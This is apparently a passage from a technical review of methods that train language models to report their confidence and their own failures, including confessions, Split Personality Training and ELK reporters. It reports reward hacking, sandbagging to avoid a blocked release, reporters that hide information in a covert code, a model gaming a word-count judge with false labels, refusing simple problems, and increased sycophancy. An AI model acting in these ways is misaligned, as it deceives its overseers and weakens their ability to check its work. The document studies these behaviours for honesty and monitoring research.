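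Finally, Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues each wrote their own versions of the methods they compared against. They used different training software, and Ni and colleagues allowed longer responses during training for RLCR than for the other methods, because a model trained with RLCR also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. Even with training on correctness alone, accuracy on AMC 2023 was 76.1% for Ma and colleagues and 85.8% for Ni and colleagues, while on MATH-500 it was 90.4% and 86.0%. When two versions of the same baseline differ this much, a five-point gap between methods is hard to interpret. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and in both papers the new method came out best.

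The two papers do agree that RLCR scored lower than correctness-only training on AIME 2024, by about 10 points for Ma and colleagues and 15 points for Ni and colleagues. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model with PPO and found the opposite on the same problems. Their model scored 75.5% with RLCR's reward and 70.5% with a reward for correctness alone. PPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards for a single question, so it would not enlarge small differences in confidence as GRPO does. That could explain the contrast, but the experiments also differ in model and training data. Training the same model with both algorithms and both rewards would test this explanation.

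There is therefore fairly good evidence that RLCR somewhat reduces accuracy on hard mathematics in Qwen3 models trained with GRPO, but only weak evidence that it does so in general. The evidence on whether DCPO reduces accuracy is mixed. CoCal's accuracy isn't affected either way, because its policy receives no confidence training.

### The costs of a separate confidence network

CoCal adds little computation. Training the small network took about 15 seconds, and scoring a response took 0.2 milliseconds, compared with an average of 372 milliseconds to generate one. PostCal needed 14 hours on one large graphics processor just to sample new responses. A version of CoCal that reads only the question can estimate confidence before the policy generates a response, though less accurately.

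CoCal's main practical limit is that it needs the numbers in the policy's last layer, so someone who can use a language model only through a company's interface can't train or run CoCal. RLCR and DCPO put the confidence in the output text, where any user can read it.

CoCal also leaves the model's own statements as overconfident as before. In the mathematics tests, the policy trained on correctness stated an average confidence of 0.974 when asked, although only 60.2% of its answers were right. An application can display the companion's score beside the answer, but the text may still claim near certainty. The model also cannot use the score while it reasons, for example to decide whether to check a step, unless a developer feeds it back.

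## Training a model to report a judgement of its own answers

CoCal's companion network estimates the policy's reliability much better than the policy's own statements do, so one could try training the policy to state the companion's estimate. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have made several similar proposals. Many go beyond estimating the chance that an answer is right, and train a model to report when it has broken an instruction, cheated on a test or hidden something from the user.

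### Copying a judge's estimates

The basic version has three steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to many questions, mark some of them right or wrong, and train a second model, the judge, to estimate the chance that an answer is right.
2. Run the judge on a much larger set of the model's answers and keep its estimates as labels.
3. Train the first model to write the label after its answer.

The judge helps when few answers have marks. People might check a thousand answers, and the judge could then label a million. If every answer had a mark, the judge would be unnecessary, because training could use the marks directly, as RLCR and Self-REF do.

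Training a model to copy the judge also teaches it to ignore differences that the judge can't detect. Suppose the judge can't tell two answers apart and gives both a 0.6 chance of being right. The model recalled one answer, which has a 0.9 chance of being right, and guessed the other, which has a 0.3 chance. If the model's internal state differs between the two cases, training on marks for correctness could teach it to state 0.9 and 0.3. Training on the judge's labels teaches it to state 0.6 both times, and the more informative estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 would each receive a squared error of 0.09.

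A 2025 forum proposal that later became *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this basic form, but with a written report instead of a number. When the model finishes its answer, the software inserts a special token and the model writes the report, which the user never sees. In the original plan, a stronger language model would examine each answer and write the report that the smaller model should learn to produce. It would look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The plan was to use 2,000 to 3,000 examples and have people check 10–20% of them.

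One commenter objected that the stronger model would see only text, so training another model to imitate the stronger model's reports would not directly reward it for using its own internal states. Access to those states was the main argument for the method. The reply was to train on cases where the correct report is already known. For example, if people know a task's intended solution, they can count any other route to a high score as a hack. Training then relies on known facts instead of the stronger model's opinion, but it is limited to failures that people can recognise or set up.

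*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes its labels from measurements of the model's internals. One of these is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation and records how the output changes. Such labels contain information that a judge can't get from the text. But they describe the model at the time of measurement, and training it to explain itself could change the computations it is learning to explain.

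### Why the labels go stale

A mark on a particular answer stays valid as the model changes. If Sydney was the wrong answer to a question last month, it is still wrong now. But an estimate attached only to the question can become outdated, because it depends on how well the model answers. Suppose the judge gives a type of algebra problem 0.4 because the model solves 40% of such problems. If the model solves 80% after more training but still states 0.4, it is badly underconfident even though it matches its label.

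Estimates attached to answers also become outdated as the model changes, though more slowly. The judge learned from the earlier model's mistakes, and the later model may make different ones. If the judge reads internal activations, training can also change what those activations represent. Wang and colleagues found this kind of weakness when they tested old estimators on updated models. The third step of the basic method also trains the model, so the labels can start to become outdated while the model is learning them. The remedy is to repeat the cycle with new answers and a retrained judge.

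In the forum discussion of *Split Personality Training*, a commenter thought a separate judge would be simpler, because one set of weights might not keep two roles apart, and two personalities of one model seemed more likely to collude than two separate models. A separate judge could also read the main model's activations. The proposal's author replied that such a judge would fall behind as the main model improved, and would have to keep relearning what the main model's activations meant. The commenter then suggested fine-tuning a copy of the latest main model as the judge, and repeating only that short stage after each update.

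Using a separate model to judge the answers seems a good solution wherever a developer has the resources to store and run one. Boltz-1 does much the same, with a confidence model that began as a copy of its structure model. Putting the judgement in the main model saves the second set of weights, but training the judgement can then change the answers.

### Which gradients reach the answers

A training example can consist of a question, an answer and a judgement, with the loss computed only on the judgement. The answer is fixed text, so the loss doesn't directly make that answer more or less likely. But the gradient of the loss still reaches the model's weights in two ways.

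When the model writes the judgement, it uses attention to read the internal states of earlier tokens. The gradient flows back through those states and trains the model to process answers in ways that make them easier to judge. The gradient also updates the weights that compute the judgement tokens. As in Self-REF and DCPO, the model uses the same weights to write its answers, so both updates can change its later answers.

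The original proposal for *Split Personality Training* included an optional stop-gradient between the two outputs, and the prediction that this would make the reports worse but remove any risk of influence on the main answers. The first part is plausible, but the second is too optimistic if both outputs share their weights, because the stop-gradient blocks only the path through attention. Gradients from the judgement's own positions still update the shared weights. The proposal also included a plan to measure whether training the second output affected the first, and a shared model needs that check even with the stop-gradient.

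### Two answering heads on one world model

A model trained on a judge's labels may learn to predict those labels instead of reporting its own conclusions. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to make honest reporting easier to learn.

He considered a model that receives several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People write the training answers after watching video of what happened next. The model could translate each question into the terms of its own world model and report what it finds there, or it could predict what the people would write. Both methods give the same answers wherever the people are right. If someone blackmails Alice and hides it well, only the first method would reveal the blackmail.

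Christiano worried that training would favour imitating people's answers over answering honestly, because a good world model already contains a model of people and little needs to be added to imitate them. In his illustration, describing the world model takes a trillion bits, the head that answers honestly takes 10,000, and the head that imitates people takes 1,000. Training that favours the shortest description would produce the imitating head, which is 9,000 bits shorter.

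His proposal was to learn both heads on one world model and require them to agree on a carefully checked training set. Learning first settles half the world model and both heads, which takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. It then fills in the other half, which includes how people use language, and accepts only versions in which the two heads agree. If just one version in $2^{10{,}000}$ passes, the requirement itself supplies 10,000 bits that the description no longer has to contain. The total is

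$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the imitating head alone. The honest head therefore no longer costs extra, but nothing yet favours it. For that, Christiano suggested having both a quick labelling process and a more reliable one, and using the reliable one to find examples where the quick one errs. On those examples a head that imitates the quick process gives wrong answers. He also wanted the training labels to be free of any error that the model itself could recognise.

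Agreement between the heads is meant to shape the shared world model, and a stop-gradient that completely shielded the shared layers would prevent this. But Christiano treated the honest head as fixed when computing the disagreement. Otherwise, training could make the heads agree by simplifying the world model until every question had a simple answer, which is a form of the attached-target problem.

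Readers asked why the two heads would not become identical. Christiano replied that the term for the saved bits favors making them different, but he did not expect this formulation to work and doubted that most of the details would last. The bit counts are invented to illustrate an argument about which solution a learner would reach, and a real network trained by gradient descent may not reach that solution.

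### A reporter that leaves the predictor alone

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano, offered prizes for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer truthfully about information it already represents internally. The standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A reporter, a head or module added to read the predictor's internal state, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video will look normal even though the predictor may represent the theft.

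During the contest, the organisers gave an economic reason for leaving the predictor alone. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's budget adds only another 10% of the predictor's training cost. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts might make its forecasts worse, and developers who skipped that step would then have the better product.

One participant wanted to train the main model so that other models could easily interpret its internal representations. They said a reporter module could translate those representations instead, without changing the main model's objective, but advised against it for the same reason that training only the last layer of a pretrained language model works poorly. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović's mixed results with heads on frozen language models give this worry some support.

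The participant also expected interpretable representations to help the main task, because training can improve a network more easily when its parts are simple and fairly separate. Like the hope that confidence gradients in shared layers will help, this needs to be tested by comparing training with and without the added objective.

Leaving the predictor unchanged protects its forecasts but doesn't make the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups most of the 197 proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family. Some proposals rewarded a reporter whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state, because a reporter that only predicts what people will believe gives the same answer for a real video and a faked one. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its made-up answers. Other proposals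 rewarded answers that helped another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could earn that reward by hiding information in its choice of words, without making its answers any more truthful.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission*, proposed changing the predictor so that it has to rely on the reporter's output. A report that leaves out information then makes the forecasts worse. They argued that a reporter that imitates human beliefs would lose more information than an honest one, so training would favour honesty. The Alignment Research Center gave the design a prize, but in the category of proposals that can fail because the reporter passes information in a hidden code. The design also makes the forecasts depend on what the report can express.

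### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large language model, GPT-5 Thinking, was trained to produce a second output called a confession. After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, analyse whether the answer met each one, and list uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score affects only the reward for the confession, not the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting to cheating.

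This separation matters for the same reason as in rewards for stated confidence. If the confession's reward also trained the answer, the model could earn more reward by committing blatant violations, which are easier to confess accurately than subtle ones.

The confession judge doesn't need to know whether the model really broke a rule. It checks the evidence that the model gives for its account. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might still favour honesty. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time. Reward training then favours the trick. If a false confession also fools its judge 50% of the time, but an honest one that points to the trick convinces it 90% of the time, training favours the honest confession. (The 90% is only an illustration, and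 anything above 50% would do.)

One experiment tested whether an honest report can be easier to reward than good work, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge accepted many of them. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This result supports the claim, but word counts are an especially favourable case because a judge can easily check a miscounted sentence once the confession points it out.

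OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, where a false negative means the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher, for example 8.8% if the model had broken instructions in half its responses. Most false negatives came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

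OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data. Confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, so they are most useful for monitoring. They work least well on errors the model does not notice, which are the errors a confidence score is supposed to catch.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to list the behaviour as a failed objective instead of saying that it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores low because it has read that a high score will prevent its release. But most of the misses on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong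 answers but didn't say why.

They also tested whether confessions help a monitor, another program that looks for problems in the model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. This is partly because many of the tests measured the influence of a hint or a bias, while confessions are designed to report violations. A confession can also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

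Several readers raised Christiano's problem again in the discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues. One argued that the hard cases are those where a model does something wrong that people would not notice, then confesses only what a human checker would have found. If the confession reports no problem, verifying it is as hard as checking the original answer. On this view, confessions would help with obvious cheating but much less with very capable systems.

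Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that training may mostly strengthen tendencies a language model already has from human text. If an honest tendency is strong enough, some wrong rewards will then do little damage. Someone replied that random and systematic errors have different effects. Suppose an honest confession earns the reward 80% of the time, because the checker sometimes gets the facts wrong, while a confession that predicts the checker's opinion always earns it. More training then favours predicting the checker's opinion. A third commenter thought that varied scenarios could reduce this advantage if the model can't tell exactly how the checker will judge each one. The word-count experiment can't settle the argument, because the judge there could verify an admission once it received one.

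### Separate rewards and separate weights

Confessions are rewarded separately from answers, but the same network writes both. Barak and colleagues present the shared network as an advantage because the confession can draw on the activations behind the answer, including reasoning that the model never wrote down. Sharing a network also means that training the confession can change later answers.

For example, suppose one shared parameter $\theta$ affects both the chance of taking a shortcut and the chance of admitting it, and $\phi$ affects only the admission:

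$$P(\text{shortcut}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad P(\text{admission}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\phi)}}.$$

Both parameters start at 0, so both chances are 0.5. If an honest admission earns a reward of 1, the expected reward has a slope of 0.25 with respect to each parameter, and one training step of size 1 raises both parameters to 0.25. The chance of admitting a shortcut rises to 0.62, as intended. The chance of taking one also rises, to 0.56, even though the reward for the confession was never applied to the answer. With the opposite sign on $\theta$ in the first formula, shortcuts would become rarer. Practice in recognising failures could plausibly help a model avoid them, so the effect on a real model might be good or bad.

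OpenAI trained a control model in the same way but without the confession channel. Comparing the quality of the two models' answers, and how often they broke instructions, would measure the effect of confession training on the answers. Neither of the two posts on confessions includes that comparison, so they don't establish that the training leaves the answers unchanged.

The finished version of *Split Personality Training* separates the weights too. It uses a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on or off and can train while the original network stays frozen. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, the model first writes its normal answer with the adapter off. The software then inserts the special token and a short instruction and switches the adapter on. Finally, the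 model writes a private review that ends in a pass or fail verdict.

| Method | Report's score affects the answer's reward | Report training updates the weights that write answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | Yes |
| DCPO | No | Yes |
| Confessions | No | Yes |
| Split Personality Training with an adapter | No | No |
| CoCal | No | No |

*Split Personality Training* makes the same comparison with confessions. It also discusses Self-Report Fine-Tuning, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives in other tests. Both methods train the weights used for normal answers, so making the reports more honest could in theory reduce the models' ability. Split Personality Training trains an adapter instead, and when the adapter is off, the original network computes exactly what it did before.

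This guarantee covers the adapter's training but not every use of the review. If a developer discards answers that fail the review and trains the main model on the rest, the verdicts affect the model's later answers by determining its training data. Updating the main model can also make the adapter less reliable, because the adapter was trained to work with an earlier version.

### Training for self-consistency

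*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train language models to be consistent with themselves. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that show only across several answers. For example, a model may change its answer to a factual question when the user expresses an opinion, and each answer can look reasonable on its own.

They represent consistency by a function $\phi$, which is higher when a group of outputs fits together better, and suggest adding it to the ordinary training objective:

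$$\max_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's score on its ordinary task, so higher is better, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. The outputs can include the model's descriptions of itself, such as "I would refuse this request" or "I solve about 70% of mathematics problems". Pres and colleagues distinguish self-description, which changes the description to fit the behaviour, from self-alignment, which changes the behaviour to fit the description.

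The function $\phi$ alone doesn't determine whether training corrects a model's estimate or changes its performance. Suppose a model states that it solves 40% of a set of problems and actually solves 80%. Let $d$ be the stated share, $b$ the actual one, and $\phi=-(d-b)^2$. The slope of $\phi$ is $+0.8$ for $d$ and $-0.8$ for $b$, so training can improve consistency equally fast by raising the estimate or by making the model worse.

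| What training can change | Final stated share | Final actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the description | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the behaviour | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both, at equal speed | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three results are perfectly consistent. An ordinary reward for correct answers helps prevent the last two, but only if it is strong enough. If that reward is $b$, it contributes 1 to the slope and consistency contributes $-0.8\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is above 1.25, training at first lowers the model's performance.

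Pres and colleagues include among their examples a score for how well a model predicts its success on a question before answering. When Li and colleagues trained a model using only a reward of this kind, it learned to refuse simple problems.

Applying the consistency reward only to the words of the description removes the direct incentive to change the behaviour. But if both come from the same weights, the behaviour can still shift, as with confessions. An adapter used only for descriptions would prevent this.

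Pres and colleagues recognise part of the problem and warn of degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend either training on helpfulness at the same time or penalising large changes from the original model. They leave open how much consistency training might reduce a model's abilities. They think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if the model explained its behaviour reliably, since people could then use it where current models are too unpredictable.

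Even without self-descriptions, a model can become consistent in the wrong behaviour. A model that agrees with users too readily could become consistent by giving the agreeable answer whether or not the user has expressed an opinion. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In Pres and colleagues' own example of factual consistency, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject every statement that contradicts this. Japan has had several emperors since Meiji, so a perfectly consistent model would spread the error to related questions.

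They also propose that a model could search for its own weaknesses by writing prompts that make it break a given rule. The consistency score is high when an attack works. If training rewards both the attack and the response, the model can raise the score either by writing better attacks or by giving in more easily. The reward should therefore train only the attack, and the developer can later train the model to resist the attacks that succeed. Pres and colleagues suggest something close to this in practice.

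The purpose of self-alignment is to change the model's behaviour. For instance, a model can score its own summaries, and training then makes the highly scored ones more likely. This can improve the summaries if the model is better at judging them than at writing them. But training against any judge, including the model itself, can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing the task well.

Pres and colleagues expect the two directions to help each other, because a better-behaved model should be easier to describe and a model that describes itself well should be easier to correct. To find out whether the descriptions or the behaviour changed, one can save a copy of the model before training and compare the new descriptions with the old behaviour. In the problem-set example, a new estimate of 0.8 would match the old success rate, so the description would have improved. If the new estimate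 were 0.6, it would match only the new success rate, and testing the trained model alone would show perfect consistency but not the 20-point drop in accuracy.
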